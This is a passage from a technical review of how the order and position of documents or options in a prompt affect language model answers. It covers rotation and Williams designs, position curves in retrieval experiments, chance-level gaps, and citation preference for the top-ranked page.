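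This example also shows that a model can be very sensitive to order even when its position curve, which plots the average outcome against a document's position, is flat. Document A stands in each position twice, once with a total of +1 and once with −1, so its curve is flat at zero, as are those of B and C. Yet the order completely determines the outcome. A flat curve means only that no position gives a document an advantage on average. In Hanna and Feng's results for Claude Haiku 4.5, changes in opposite directions cancelled across questions, while in a precedence cycle they cancel within a single question.

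The reason that rotation leaves cycles untouched takes a few lines of algebra. Let *b*(*i*, *j*) be the amount the outcome rises when document *i* comes before *j*. It falls by the same amount when *j* comes first, so *b*(*j*, *i*) = −*b*(*i*, *j*). Now move the first document, *x*, to the end, which is also a rotation. Every pair without *x* keeps its order and every pair with *x* reverses, so the outcome changes by

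−2 × (the sum of *b*(*x*, *j*) over all other documents *j*).

In a cycle, each document's gains from preceding some documents equal its losses from preceding others. In the table, A gains 1 by preceding B and loses 1 by preceding C. These gains and losses sum to zero for every document, so no rotation changes the outcome.

In the opposite case, each document has a strength *s*, and *b*(*i*, *j*) = *s*ᵢ − *s*ⱼ. Summed over all pairs, document *i* in position *p* contributes *s*ᵢ × (*K* + 1 − 2*p*). This depends only on the document and its position, so it amounts to a position effect, and rotation cancels it. Yuan and Yuan use a known theorem to show that any set of pairwise precedence effects is the sum of a part of this kind and a part made of cycles.

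Cycles can therefore matter even if a model has no circular preferences. The invented model's habit of believing the later of two pages splits into the two parts. Most of it looks like recency, because a page near the end is more likely to come after its rival. The rest is cyclic and makes up the fifth of the variance that rotation left. For pairwise effects that are equally strong on average and unrelated to one another, Yuan and Yuan give the expected cyclic share as (*K* − 2)/(3*K*), which is one sixth for four items and about 27 percent for ten.

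Their more general result divides the *K*! possible orders into (*K* − 1)! groups, each made up of one order and its rotations. There are 6 such groups for four documents, 24 for five and 362,880 for ten. Rotating an order always gives an order in the same group. The variance of the outcome over all orders is the variance within the groups plus the variance between the group averages. Averaging over rotations removes the variance within groups but leaves the variance between them. A test for disagreement among the same rotations measures only the variance within groups.

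An audit on a set of rotations therefore fails to detect exactly the order effects that remain in an average over those rotations. Each group puts every document in every position once, so position effects vary only within groups, while cycle effects vary only between them. Yuan and Yuan prove that the same trade-off holds for a family of designs, and that the number of independent order effects a design leaves depends only on how many orders it uses. An experimenter with *K* calls can't reduce that number by choosing other orders from this family, but can choose which effects remain.

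Rotation also preserves most neighbours. In the five rotations of A B C D E, A and B are adjacent four times, and A and C never are. Reversing the orders does not change this. If a model handles two contradictory pages differently when one directly follows the other, rotations and their reversals will still give an unbalanced result.

### The Williams design

A set of orders that E. J. Williams published in 1949, for experiments in which one treatment may affect the next, avoids both problems. For four documents, numbered 0 to 3, the orders are 0132, 1203, 2310 and 3021. The first is a zigzag through the list: first, second, last, third. Each of the others comes from the one before by replacing every document with the next in the list, with 0 following 3. In letters, the four orders are

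1. A B D C
2. B C A D
3. C D B A
4. D A C B

Each document appears in each position once, as in a rotation. The table below shows how often the first document of each pair precedes the second.

| Pair | Williams orders with the first document ahead | Count | Count in the rotations of A B C D |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B | 1 and 4 | 2 of 4 | 3 of 4 |
| A, C | 1 and 4 | 2 of 4 | 2 of 4 |
| A, D | 1 and 2 | 2 of 4 | 1 of 4 |
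| B, C | 1 and 2 | 2 of 4 | 3 of 4 |
| B, D | 1 and 2 | 2 of 4 | 2 of 4 |
| C, D | 2 and 3 | 2 of 4 | 3 of 4 |

Orders 3 and 4 are orders 1 and 2 reversed, so each document comes before every other in two of the four orders. Each document also comes immediately after each of the others exactly once. The design uses four calls, the same as rotation, and removes position effects, precedence cycles and adjacency effects. It leaves only more complicated effects that involve several documents.

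For five documents, the same recipe starts from A B E C D and gives B C A D E, C D B E A, D E C A B and E A D B C. Every pair of documents is adjacent in two of these five orders. Adding the five reversed orders also makes each document come before every other one as often as after it, and brings the total to ten calls.

These guarantees hold on average over random starting orders, so an experimenter should shuffle the documents separately for each question before assigning them the letters A, B, C and so on.

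### What the tests found

Yuan and Yuan tested seven open models on six-option questions from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. They read the probability each model gave to each option's letter, without having it generate text. For each set of six orders, they averaged these probabilities and measured the distance from the model's average over all orders, which they estimated from 64 random orders per question. The table gives the squared distance as a share of the total order variance. It also shows how often the answer changed when they started from a different random order, for a single call and for averages over six calls.

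| Model | Order variance left by rotation (%) | Left by Williams orders (%) | Answer changed, single call (%) | Answer changed, rotation (%) | Answer changed, Williams (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | 13.5 | 5.2 | 29.8 | 14.2 | 9.7 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 11.1 | 6.6 | 27.2 | 13.8 | 9.4 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 11.6 | 4.6 | 34.5 | 16.9 | 11.1 |
| Olmo-3-7B | 9.8 | 4.5 | 54.7 | 27.5 | 20.0 |
| Olmo-Hybrid-7B | 9.1 | 3.6 | 49.6 | 23.3 | 16.8 |
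| Nemotron-3-30B | 7.7 | 2.9 | 45.4 | 20.3 | 16.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 4.5 | 2.0 | 56.8 | 28.1 | 20.2 |

Averaging over rotations removed 86 to 95 percent of the order variance, and an audit over the same rotations captured the same share. Rotating takes few model calls and is usually enough to show whether a model is sensitive to order. The remaining 5 to 14 percent still matters for individual questions. After six calls, Llama-3.1-8B changed its answer in 28 percent of comparisons between starting orders.

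Rotation does worse with more options. With six options, six random orders leave about 16.5 percent of the order variance, and rotation left less than that on all seven models. With ten options, ten random orders leave about 10 percent, and rotation left more than that on six of the seven models, though sometimes by a small margin. On Qwen3.8-27B it left 15.5 percent. The Williams orders left between 2.5 and 5.0 percent. The ten-option results use 200 questions per model, compared with 500 for six options.

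Pooled over the seven models, the Williams orders were only 0.69 percentage points more accurate than rotation, with a confidence interval from 0.01 to 1.36. This gain missed the significance threshold that Yuan and Yuan had set in advance, and no single model showed a significant gain. The design brings the average closer to what the model would answer over all possible orders, but the model may be wrong in most of them.

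It is less certain how far cycles in particular are responsible. Yuan and Yuan ran all 720 document orders for each of 192 questions on three of the models, which let them measure the cyclic part exactly. It was large enough to account for the whole difference between rotation and the Williams orders. But they had also predicted that cycles would explain why rotation does worse than random pairs of an order and its reversal on Qwen3.8-27B, and their test of this prediction was not significant.

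Another test had five models judge which of four responses to a prompt was best, for 500 prompts, with the responses shown in all 24 orders. Rotation left 6.0 to 10.8 percent of the order variance, and the Williams orders left 3.3 to 7.7 percent. The Williams orders again left less than rotation on every model.

A simpler test of whether rotation leaves any order effect is to shuffle the base order, rotate again and compare the two averages. If rotation removed every order effect, the answer would never change. Zhang (2026), in *IJev*, ran this test on five open models with up to 8 billion parameters and five sets of questions, including multiple-choice exams and sorting customer messages into 20 categories. With a single call, one shuffle changed between 7.9 and 59.7 percent of the answers, depending on the model and the questions. For the smallest model, Qwen3-1.7B, the average was 37.8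 percent. Averaging over rotations with the AnyJev method, which also corrects for preferences for particular positions, reduced this to 19.5 percent, though it was still 31.2 percent on the exam questions.

The *AnyJev Technical Report* suggests sorting the options by their text before rotating them, which reduces the flip rate to zero. But the result still depends on which of the (*K* − 1)! groups the sorting selects, and a different sorting rule could give a different answer. The flip rate would be zero even for a model that depended heavily on order, because sorting makes the procedure reproducible.

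Zhang tries to reduce this dependence by using several groups. The method first scores each option separately and sorts the options by score. In each of 20 rounds, it averages the probabilities over the rotations of the current order, then sorts the options again by those averages. The final answer is the average over the rounds. For Qwen3-1.7B, this raised average accuracy from 54.4 to 56.2 percent. For 20 options, the method takes 400 calls with the full list, compared with 20 for a single set of rotations, and still reaches at most 20 groups.

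Testing only *K* orders can also overstate worst-case accuracy. In *Reducing Order Sensitivity in Decision Models*, Liu, Go and colleagues (2026) tested ten decision models, which return a probability for each option in a list without writing any text. They measured the share of questions that a model answered correctly in every order tried. On MMLU-Pro, this share was between 35.8 and 86.5 percent of the model's average accuracy. They used *K* orders per question, which put each option in each position once, and they note that this understates order sensitivity. A model that answers correctly in all *K* orders may fail in another, so the true worst-case share can be no higher than the one measured.

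They also found that the problem grows with the number of options. OpenAI's Decisions API kept 97.8 percent of its average accuracy with 4 options and 44.2 percent with 151. This comparison is not entirely fair, because the number of orders tested also rose from 4 to 151, and a model that has to be right in every order has more chances to fail. The flip rate between pairs of orders doesn't increase just because there are more pairs.

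Evidence from judged texts is closer to the case of retrieved documents, because the items are longer and the model reads them together. In *PRISM*, Yamamoto and Kuroki (2026) had Jev, a commercial decision model, score 16 summaries of a news article in one call, and repeated this for 100 articles. The scores' rank correlation with expert ratings was 0.587 with a single order. Averaging over eight orders raised it to 0.647, about the same as when the model scored each summary in a separate call.

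They also measured how the scores changed when the prompt told the model to give more or less weight to a quality such as length or formality. The correlation between these changes in different runs was 0.68 when the order stayed the same and 0.32 when it differed, a drop that chance alone cannot explain. The order affected how the model responded to the instruction as well as the scores themselves, and subtracting only a fixed bonus for each position would not correct for this.

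None of these experiments asked a model to write an answer from retrieved documents and cite them. The items were answer options, categories, candidate responses or summaries, and in nearly all cases the experimenters read probabilities or scores instead of generated text. The counts and the algebra hold for any items, so when five web pages are rotated, one page of each pair will certainly come first more often than the other. How much order sensitivity remains after rotation is less certain, because applying the percentages above to long documents is an inference. The effect could be larger for documents, because a model's answer may depend on which page comes first when one contradicts or corrects another. It could also be smaller if most of the sensitivity comes from prompt length, which would act mainly through position.

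Precedence effects are also easier to detect when a model returns probabilities, because two identical prompts give almost identical results and a difference between groups of rotations is directly visible. A citation rate based on a few runs varies by chance, so an experimenter would first have to subtract that chance variance, as with position effects.

### Averaging over orders as a remedy

Reordering the items can reduce order effects as well as measure them. A system can ask the model several times with the items in different orders and combine the answers. An early form of this method is permutation self-consistency, which Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Found in the Middle* for ranking lists. It shuffles the list repeatedly while keeping the instructions the same, collects the model's ranking each time, and returns the central ranking, the one closest to all the others.

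Tang and colleagues tested this on five datasets of sorting tasks and of ranking retrieved passages by relevance. Scores improved by up to 34 to 52 percent for Mistral, 7 to 18 percent for GPT-3.5 and 8 to 16 percent for the 70-billion-parameter version of LLaMA 2. They also proved that the method converges to the true ranking if the order of the items disturbs the model's rankings at random. A systematic bias, such as always preferring the later of two conflicting items, is not random in this sense, but enough shuffles still balance it because each of the two items comes first about half the time.

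The choice of orders determines the cost. Averaging over all *K*! orders removes order sensitivity completely, but this is out of reach beyond a handful of items. Averaging over *m* random orders works for any number of items and leaves a share of the order variance equal to

(*K*! − *m*) / (*m* × (*K*! − 1)),

which is close to 1/*m* unless *m* is a sizeable fraction of *K*!. Two orders leave about half of it, and five leave about a fifth. The *K* rotations are the smallest set that puts each item in each position once. Williams orders add balanced precedence at the same cost for an even number of items and at twice the cost for an odd number.

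If a system can make only two calls, reversing the order is better than rotating it. In their judging test, Yuan and Yuan compared the average of an order and its reversal with the average of an order and the next rotation. The reversed pair gave the more stable choice for all five models, although the difference was small for some.

Most of the accuracy gain comes from averaging over several orders, rather than from which orders are chosen. In the six-option tests above, averaging over rotations raised each model's accuracy by 4.5 to 8.7 percentage points compared with a single call. Switching from rotation to the Williams orders added about two points at most, and it slightly lowered the accuracy of two models. Almost any varied set of orders can therefore be used to improve answers, which agrees with what Xu and colleagues found for grading.

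Averaging over ten orders of ten retrieved documents takes ten calls and gives the model ten times as much text to read. The calls can run at the same time, so the user need not wait ten times as long, but the provider still pays for all of them. Scoring each document in its own call would avoid order effects, as it did for the summaries, but it doesn't work for a question whose answer has to combine several documents, because the model then needs them in the same prompt.

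Combining the results is also harder. A system can average probabilities, take the majority vote on a short answer, or average how often each document is cited, but it cannot average several paragraphs of text with citations. It could choose the answer that agrees most with the others, but that answer's text and citations would still come from a single document order.

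## Experiments that move one relevant document

Most experiments on retrieved documents move only one of them. The experimenter starts with a question with a known answer, a gold document and several distractors. The gold document is placed first, then further down, then last, while the distractors keep their order. Plotting accuracy against the gold document's position gives a position curve. Researchers often summarize the curve by its position gap, the accuracy at the best position minus the accuracy at the worst.

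With a gold document G and four distractors, the five prompts are G 1 2 3 4, 1 G 2 3 4, 1 2 G 3 4, 1 2 3 G 4 and 1 2 3 4 G. Each distractor shifts by at most one place, whereas rotation puts every document in every position. Moving only G is enough when no other document contains the answer, because the distractors don't need to be compared with each other. With twenty documents, experimenters often test only the first, fifth, tenth, fifteenth and last positions to reduce the number of model calls. In real search results, several documents may contain the answer, and position tends to matter less.

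A weakness of this design is that moving G out of first place puts distractor 1 there. If the distractors are in search order, distractor 1 is the one that looks most relevant. A drop in accuracy can therefore mean that the model makes less use of a document further down, or that a wrong document at the top misleads it.

### The U-shaped curve

The design became standard with Liu and colleagues, who used 2,655 questions that people had typed into Google, each with a Wikipedia paragraph that answers it. A search program picked the most relevant Wikipedia passages without the answer as distractors. The prompts held 10, 20 or 30 passages of up to 100 tokens each. The table shows the percentage of correct answers with 20 passages and, for comparison, with no passages and with the gold passage alone.

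| Model | 1st | 5th | 10th | 15th | 20th | No passages | Gold only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 75.8 | 57.2 | 53.8 | 55.4 | 63.2 | 56.1 | 88.3 |
| Claude-1.3 | 59.9 | 55.9 | 56.8 | 57.2 | 60.1 | 48.3 | 76.1 |
| MPT-30B-Instruct | 53.7 | 51.8 | 52.2 | 52.7 | 56.3 | 31.5 | 81.9 |
| LongChat-13B (16K) | 68.6 | 57.4 | 55.3 | 52.5 | 55.0 | 35.0 | 83.4 |

GPT-3.5-Turbo shows the study's well-known U-shaped curve, with a gap of 22 points between the best and worst positions of the gold passage. When the gold passage was tenth or fifteenth, the model did worse than with no passages. There, the 19 distractors reduced accuracy by more than the gold passage raised it.

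The other three models never fell below their scores without passages, and their curves are less pronounced. The curves for Claude-1.3 and MPT-30B-Instruct are U-shaped but only about four points deep. LongChat-13B scored much higher with the gold passage at the start than in the middle, but hardly any higher with it at the end. Adding distractors hurt MPT-30B-Instruct far more than moving the gold passage did. It scored 81.9 percent with the gold passage alone and 56.3 percent with 19 distractors and the gold passage in its best position, a loss of 25.6 points.

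The U shape remained under several changes to the set-up. With 30 passages, the accuracy of the long-prompt version of GPT-3.5-Turbo fell from 73.4 percent when the relevant passage came first to 50.5 percent when it came tenth. GPT-4, tested on 500 of the questions, was more accurate overall but had the same kind of curve. Replacing the distractors with random Wikipedia passages made every model more accurate, but accuracy was still lowest in the middle. Shuffling the distractors and telling the models that they were shuffled lowered accuracy slightly at the very start and raised it slightly elsewhere, as one would expect if the models give slightly more weight to the top search result.

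Liu and colleagues also tested whether the position of the question caused the models' sensitivity to document position. These models process text from left to right, interpreting each word using only the words before it. When the question comes last, a model processes all the passages without having seen the question. The researchers therefore placed the question both before and after the passages.

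In a simpler task, the prompt lists pairs of random codes and the model must return the partner of a given code. With 300 pairs, the long-prompt GPT-3.5-Turbo's accuracy fell to 45.6 percent in its worst position, but it made no mistakes when the question came both before and after the pairs. On the Wikipedia passages, the same change helped slightly when the gold passage was first and hurt slightly when it was anywhere else. Knowing the question in advance evidently helps a model find an exact match, but it does much less when the model has to choose between passages that all look relevant.

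### Curves with other shapes

In *Lost but Not Only in the Middle* (2025), Hutter, Rau and colleagues tested shorter prompts of five and ten passages and moved the gold passage through every position. With five passages and distractors that a search program had rated relevant, Llama-2-7B scored 12.5 percent lower on Google questions when the gold passage was last than when it was first. Solar, with 10.7 billion parameters, scored 2.7 percent lower, but Mixtral scored 6.8 percent higher. On questions that combine facts from two passages, Llama-2-7B did best when the gold passage was second, third or fourth.

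With random distractors, the three curves were almost flat, and the differences between first and last place shrank to between 1.2 and 2.0 percent. Only TinyLlama, with 1.1 billion parameters, still depended strongly on position. The order of passages seems to matter much only when they compete to some degree.

The results for Llama-2-7B conflict with those of Liu and colleagues, who found that the 7-billion-parameter versions of Llama-2 favoured the end of the prompt, and that only the 13- and 70-billion versions also favoured the start. The studies differ in the number of passages (20 versus 5 or 10), the search program that chose the distractors and the wording of the prompt. Any of these differences could have reversed the model's preference, so the finding that Llama-2-7B favours the end applies at most to the set-up in which it was observed.

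The clearest case of models making poor use of the last document comes from questions about images. In *Lost at the End*, Liu, Gu and colleagues (2026) gave models a picture, a question about it and ten Wikipedia passages, and placed the gold passage first, fifth or last, keeping the rest of the prompt identical. Qwen2.5-VL-7B answered 45.2 percent of about 500 questions correctly with the gold passage first, 32.3 percent with it fifth and 28.6 percent with it last. Across three models and two sets of questions, accuracy was 16 to 26 points higher with the gold passage first than with it last. In one of the six combinations, accuracy was 3 points higher with the gold passage last than with it in the middle, but still 18 points lower than with it first.

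They then removed the pictures and kept the questions and passages. The gap did not shrink in any of the three combinations, and in one it grew from 16.5 to 22.6 points. An earlier version of the paper claimed that pictures make the bias two to four times stronger. Reviewers pointed out that the comparison had changed the question set along with the pictures. The researchers ran the matched test and withdrew the claim because the results did not support it.

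In this design, a distractor moves into first place when the gold passage leaves it, and this study also helps with that weakness. When asked who operates Dresden's main station, with the gold passage last, a model named an operator of the Munich underground, taken from a passage about Munich placed first. To find out whether such passages mislead because they look relevant or because they come first, Liu, Gu and colleagues kept the gold passage last and reversed the order of the nine distractors. Qwen2.5-VL-7B then copied a wrong answer from the least relevant distractor, now first, 73 times, and from the most relevant one, now ninth, 7 times. So being first itself gave a passage influence, whether the passage was right or wrong.

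A second passage containing the answer did little to offset this. On 240 questions with two such passages, the model scored 50.8 percent with only one of them, in first place. Adding the other in last place raised the score to 53.8 percent, a difference that could be chance. With the two in fifth and last place, it scored only 41.7 percent.

The curve can also change shape between versions of a model. *BERAG* (2026) varied the position of the gold document among 20 documents for 256 questions about images. Qwen2-VL did badly when the gold document was between fifth and twelfth place. Its successor, Qwen3-VL, was more accurate overall and did much better when the gold document was in one of the first four places.

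Some tests find almost no effect. In *Retrieval Quality at Context Limit*, a Google study, Gemini 2.5 Flash answered simple factual questions very accurately wherever the relevant document was placed, even when the prompt was nearly as long as the model accepts. Accuracy that high leaves little room for a position effect to show. *Token Optimization and Context Window Management in Multi-Agent AI Workflows* (2026) tested 11 model configurations on prompts of ten short items and found no penalty for placing the important items in the middle. Placing them at the end gave a small advantage over the start, but not a significant one after correction for multiple comparisons. An exploratory test suggested that a penalty for the middle does appear with 30 items.

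*SynthDocBench* (Verma, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) tested vision models on synthetic illustrated reports averaging 51 pages. Five of the six models compared by position did worst on questions about the middle third of a report. But the questions about the middle differed from those about the beginning, so some of the difference may come from the difficulty of the questions. Moving the same gold document avoids this problem because the question stays the same.

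### Larger and newer models

Li and colleagues repeated the 2023 design in October 2026 with eight models. These ranged from Qwen3-1.7B, which has 1.7 billion parameters, to GPT-5.2 and DeepSeek-V4, which has 1.6 trillion. Each prompt held 20 documents, with the gold document first, fifth, tenth, fifteenth or last. They used 500 questions in each of four languages, and the models answered without a separate reasoning phase. The table gives the position gap in percentage points.

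| Model | Average | English | Spanish | Arabic | Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 8.0 | 6.8 | 9.8 | 6.7 | 8.5 |
| Qwen3-8B | 4.1 | 3.5 | 6.2 | 2.3 | 4.5 |
| Qwen3-30B | 3.9 | 2.3 | 5.8 | 4.3 | 3.0 |
| Qwen3-32B | 3.3 | 2.8 | 3.8 | 4.5 | 2.0 |
| Qwen3-235B | 3.2 | 2.3 | 1.2 | 5.5 | 3.8 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 3.9 | 2.1 | 3.2 | 6.3 | 3.8 |
| DeepSeek-V4 | 4.1 | 2.7 | 3.8 | 6.2 | 3.7 |
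| GPT-5.2 | 2.2 | 2.1 | 2.7 | 1.2 | 2.7 |

They conclude that larger models have less position bias. Most of the improvement comes between 1.7 and 8 billion parameters, where the average gap halves. The gap shows no clear trend from 8 billion up to DeepSeek-V4's 1.6 trillion, although GPT-5.2 has the smallest gap. Most of the models still do best with the gold document at the beginning or the end.

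Comparing these gaps with GPT-3.5-Turbo's 22 points doesn't show that the problem has nearly gone away, because Claude-1.3 already had a gap of only 4.2 points in 2023, about the same as DeepSeek-V4 has now. Li and colleagues also drew their distractors at random from the same collection, while the 2023 study used the passages that looked most relevant. Random distractors flattened the curves that Hutter and colleagues measured, so the small gaps of the newer models may partly reflect an easier test.

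A larger model helped less when the distractors were harder. Liu, Gu and colleagues compared three sizes of Qwen2.5-VL and found gaps between placing the gold passage first and placing it last of 14.5 points at 3 billion parameters, 16.5 at 7 billion and 10.5 at 32 billion. The difference between the two smaller models could be chance. The largest model outperformed the 7-billion model at every position tested, by 2.6 points with the gold passage first and by more than 8 points with it fifth or last.

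### How large a gap chance produces

The position gap is the best of the five accuracies minus the worst, so it can't be negative, and any chance difference between positions pushes it above zero. Suppose a model has no position bias, meaning that its accuracy over all possible questions is the same in every position. Moving the gold document still turns some right answers wrong and some wrong answers right, and in a sample of questions these changes won't cancel exactly.

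Let *n* be the number of questions, and let *d* be the share of them that the model gets right in one position and wrong in another, for any two positions. The difference between two accuracies then has a standard deviation of √(*d*/*n*). With five positions, the average gap is approximately

2.33 × √(*d*/(2*n*)),

where 2.33 is the average distance between the largest and smallest of five draws from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. For 500 questions, this gives the following gaps for a model with no position bias at all.

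| Answers that change between two positions (%) | Average gap (points) | Gap exceeded 1 time in 20 (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.6 | 2.7 |
| 10 | 2.3 | 3.9 |
| 20 | 3.3 | 5.5 |
| 30 | 4.0 | 6.7 |

GPT-5.2's average gap of 2.2 points is what chance would produce if about 9 percent of its answers changed between positions. For the other models from Qwen3-8B upwards, whose average gaps were 3.2 to 4.1 points, between 19 and 31 percent would have to change. Those rates are high, but a model that gets 70 percent of the questions right could reach 42 percent if its results in different positions were unrelated. So chance could account for all of GPT-5.2's gap and a good part of the others, and the ranking of the models above 8 billion parameters means little. Qwen3-1.7B's gap of 8.0 points is larger than chance would produce on average, which is at most 5.2 points even if the model's results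 in different positions were unrelated.

A gap that chance could produce may still be partly real. If the larger models had no position bias, their best and worst positions should vary from model to model, but Li and colleagues found a U shape for most of them. This is better evidence of a small remaining effect than the gaps are, though it isn't conclusive because all the models answered the same questions.

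This objection does not apply to the 2023 results. With 2,655 questions and 30 percent of answers changing, chance would produce an average gap of 1.7 points, well below Claude-1.3's gap of 4.2. An experimenter who expects 10 percent of answers to change needs about 2,700 questions to reduce the average chance gap to one point.

An easier remedy is to choose the comparison in advance. Accuracy in first place minus accuracy in last place can be negative, and it averages zero for a model without position bias. Liu, Gu and colleagues used this difference and resampled the questions to get a confidence interval. With the pictures in place, the lower ends of all six intervals for the 7- and 8-billion-parameter models were at least 12 points above zero. Resampling the best-minus-worst gap would not test for position bias in the same way, because neither the gap nor its interval can fall below zero.

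### Reasoning before answering

Li and colleagues describe thinking models, which write out a long chain of reasoning before they answer, as almost immune to position bias. In the 20-document test, DeepSeek-V3.2 and DeepSeek-V4 had flatter curves with thinking on than with it off. But their average gaps with thinking off were only about 4 points, and some of that could be chance, so there was not much bias to remove.

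For DeepSeek-V3.2, the researchers examined 65 questions that the thinking mode answered correctly in more of the five positions than the ordinary mode. The ordinary mode had failed to reconcile contradictory documents in 38 percent of these questions and had overlooked the most relevant document in 28 percent. They found no apparent reason for the remaining third. These cases explain why thinking produces more correct answers, but not necessarily why it makes the answers depend less on position, because the 65 could include questions that the ordinary mode missed in all five positions. The contradictions also suggest that some of the randomly chosen distractors were relevant.

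Their multiple-choice tests have more room for improvement. Adding "Let's think step by step" to the prompt reduced the gap in accuracy between the best and worst positions for the right option from 15.3 to 5.1 points for Qwen3-1.7B, and from 8.1 to 1.5 for DeepSeek-V4. It left the gap at 3.6 points for GPT-5.2 and raised it from 1.6 to 3.4 for DeepSeek-V3.2. In Chinese, GPT-5.2 had a gap of 20.8 points even with this instruction. Full thinking mode made DeepSeek-V3.2 less biased, but it made DeepSeek-V4, which already had little position bias, less accurate. "Almost immune" therefore fairly describes two DeepSeek models on these tests, but it may not hold for every model that reasons.

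A model can have an even curve across positions and still give unstable answers, as Llama-3.1-8B did in Hanna and Feng's tests. For some other models and question sets, reasoning had no detectable effect on the flip rate or the spread by position.

### When the gold document stays put

The experiments so far keep the distractors in one order, so with five documents they test only one of the 24 possible distractor orders for each position of the gold document. As with precedence cycles, a position curve can be flat even when the answers change a lot from one order to another.

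Zhang and colleagues ran models on all 120 orders of five retrieved passages, which together totaled less than 1,000 tokens. For each position of the gold passage, they measured the share of 1,000 questions for which reordering the other passages led to a wrong answer. For Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the rate was 50.8 percent with the gold passage first, 71.4 percent second, 81.9 percent third, and about 85 percent fourth or fifth. Their temperature setting left almost no randomness in word choice, so the differences come from the order.

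These rates are much higher than any position gap, but they come from a stricter test. The definition suggests that one wrong answer among the 24 arrangements is enough to count as a failure. If so, a model that answers wrongly in only 3 percent of arrangements, independently of each other, would fail on about half of the questions. The rates may also include questions that the model gets wrong in any order. They are a poor measure of how often a user would receive a wrong answer, but they do show that the order of the other passages can still make an answer wrong when the right passage is at the top, the best place for this model.

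The same was true of the Qwen3 models, whose rates rose until the gold passage reached third or fourth place and then levelled off or fell slightly. Larger models were less sensitive to position, but every size tested still showed the effect.

*Where You Put It Matters* (Wang, Gao and colleagues, November 2026) is the newest test and separates the two sources of change more carefully, though with sound recordings instead of documents. The researchers gave five models sets of five recordings and asked, for example, which was the longest. Each recording appeared once in every position and kept the same arbitrary two-letter label. Over 500 questions, the position gap was 5.8 points for Gemini 3.1 Pro, 6.2 for Qwen3.5 Omni Plus, 7.8 for Gemini 3.8 Flash, 11.2 for Gemini 3.5 Flash and 13.8 for Doubao Seed 2.0 Lite. The differences between positions were significant for every model, based on a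 statistical test designed for repeated results on the same questions.

For two models and two tasks, they also kept the correct recording in place and changed the order of the others. They sent each prompt twice to measure how often the answers changed by chance. When judging speech for signs of a motor disorder, Gemini 3.8 Flash's answers changed on 12.7 percent of identical prompts and 20.0 percent of reordered ones. When judging length, they changed on 16.2 and 17.8 percent, a difference that could be chance. Qwen3.5 Omni Plus's answers changed more often with reordering than with repetition on both tasks, by 7.5 and 10.8 percentage points. Both the place of the correct recording and the order of the others therefore had an effect, though in one of the four cases the effect of order was too small to distinguish from noise.

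Their results also show that a single curve can hide two opposite ones. When the question asked for the longest recording, Gemini 3.8 Flash did 12.3 points worse with that recording in first place than elsewhere. When it asked for the shortest, the model did 15.0 points better with that recording first. The gap was 24.4 points for the longest-recording question and 18.1 for the shortest, but 10.8 when the two were pooled. Questions about documents vary at least as much, so averaging over them could hide similar differences.

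Position can also change how models compare. Qwen3.5 Omni Plus was about 4 points more accurate than Gemini 3.8 Flash on average, but 11.2 points more accurate when the correct recording came first. A benchmark that used only that order would have overstated Qwen's average lead.

It is uncertain how far these results apply to text, because comparing recordings requires a model to weigh all of them, while a question about a fact may need only one document. The newest models Li and colleagues tested on documents are GPT-5.2 and DeepSeek-V4. Verma and colleagues included the later GPT-5.4, but they compared different questions at different depths instead of moving the evidence. OpenAI and Google have since released newer models, whose position curves could differ from their predecessors', as Qwen3-VL's did from Qwen2-VL's.

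## Experiments on which source is cited or believed

The experiments with one gold document score each answer as right or wrong. When two documents support the same answer, swapping them may change which one the model cites without changing the answer. Swapping documents that contradict each other may change the answer.

### Two matched pages and one citation

Vishwakarma and colleagues, at the software company Sprinklr, tested what makes a model cite one page ahead of a rival. They started from 100 product reviews and had GPT-4o replace the brand names with invented ones, so that a famous name couldn't attract citations. GPT-4o then wrote pairs of texts that were alike except for one feature, such as whether the page states a price. They tested 18 features, including the page's place in the search results. Each feature had 80 pairs, with three wordings of the question per pair and five runs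 of each prompt. They ran both orders of the two pages for every feature except place in the results, which had only one because the order was itself the feature. The total was 42,000 runs per model, or 252,000 for the six models.

The outcome of a run was the page whose web address appeared first in the answer. When the pages were otherwise alike, the models nearly always cited the one at the top. The odds for the top page are the probability that a model cites it first divided by the probability that it doesn't, so a model with no preference has odds of 1. The odds were 1,795 for GPT-5 Mini, 2,002 for GPT-5, and more than 10,000 for GPT-5.2, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Kimi K2 Thinking. Taken literally, odds of 1,795 mean a probability of 99.94 percent.

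This effect is much larger than the modest one that Chen and Koudas found with eight sources, and much of the difference comes from the design. The paired texts gave a model nothing but position to choose by, so even a slight preference for the top could decide every run. Most answers also cited only one page. One address appeared in 86.4 percent of answers, two or more in 10.5 percent, and none in 3.1 percent. The second page can still get a citation in an answer that cites several pages, but here it usually got none.

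The statistical model adds to the size of the odds. Take one of the other 17 features, and let A be the version of the page that the researchers expected to win. The log-odds that the model cites A first are

*β*₀ + *β*₁*X* + *u* + *v*,

where *X* is +½ if A comes first in the results and −½ if it comes second. A's log-odds are therefore *β*₀ + *β*₁/2 in one order and *β*₀ − *β*₁/2 in the other. Their average, *β*₀, measures the content, and their difference, *β*₁, measures the order. This is rotation for two documents, carried out on the log-odds scale. If a model cites A in 90 percent of runs when it comes first and in 50 percent when it comes second, the log-odds are 2.2 and 0. Then *β*₀ is 1.1, which means odds of 3 in favour of A's content, and *β*₁ is 2.2.

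The other two terms are random shifts. All runs on the same pair share *u*, and those in the same order also share *v*. These shifts keep the analysis from counting five runs of one prompt as five independent results. A model with such terms is called a mixed-effects model.

In the test of position, A always came first, so *X* never changed and the researchers left that term out. The resulting odds are for a typical pair, one for which *u* and *v* are zero, and can be much more extreme than the odds over all runs. Suppose that a model cites the top page in every run for nine pairs out of ten, and the bottom page in every run for the tenth. Fitting such data requires very large differences between pairs. If the shifts have a standard deviation of 7, odds of 10,000 for a typical pair correspond to the top page winning only about 90 percent of all runs. The odds therefore don't convert directly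 into a citation rate. Vishwakarma and colleagues treat any value above 10,000 as a clear win whose exact size can't be determined from the data, so GPT-5's 2,002 isn't good evidence that it favours the top page less than GPT-5.2 does.

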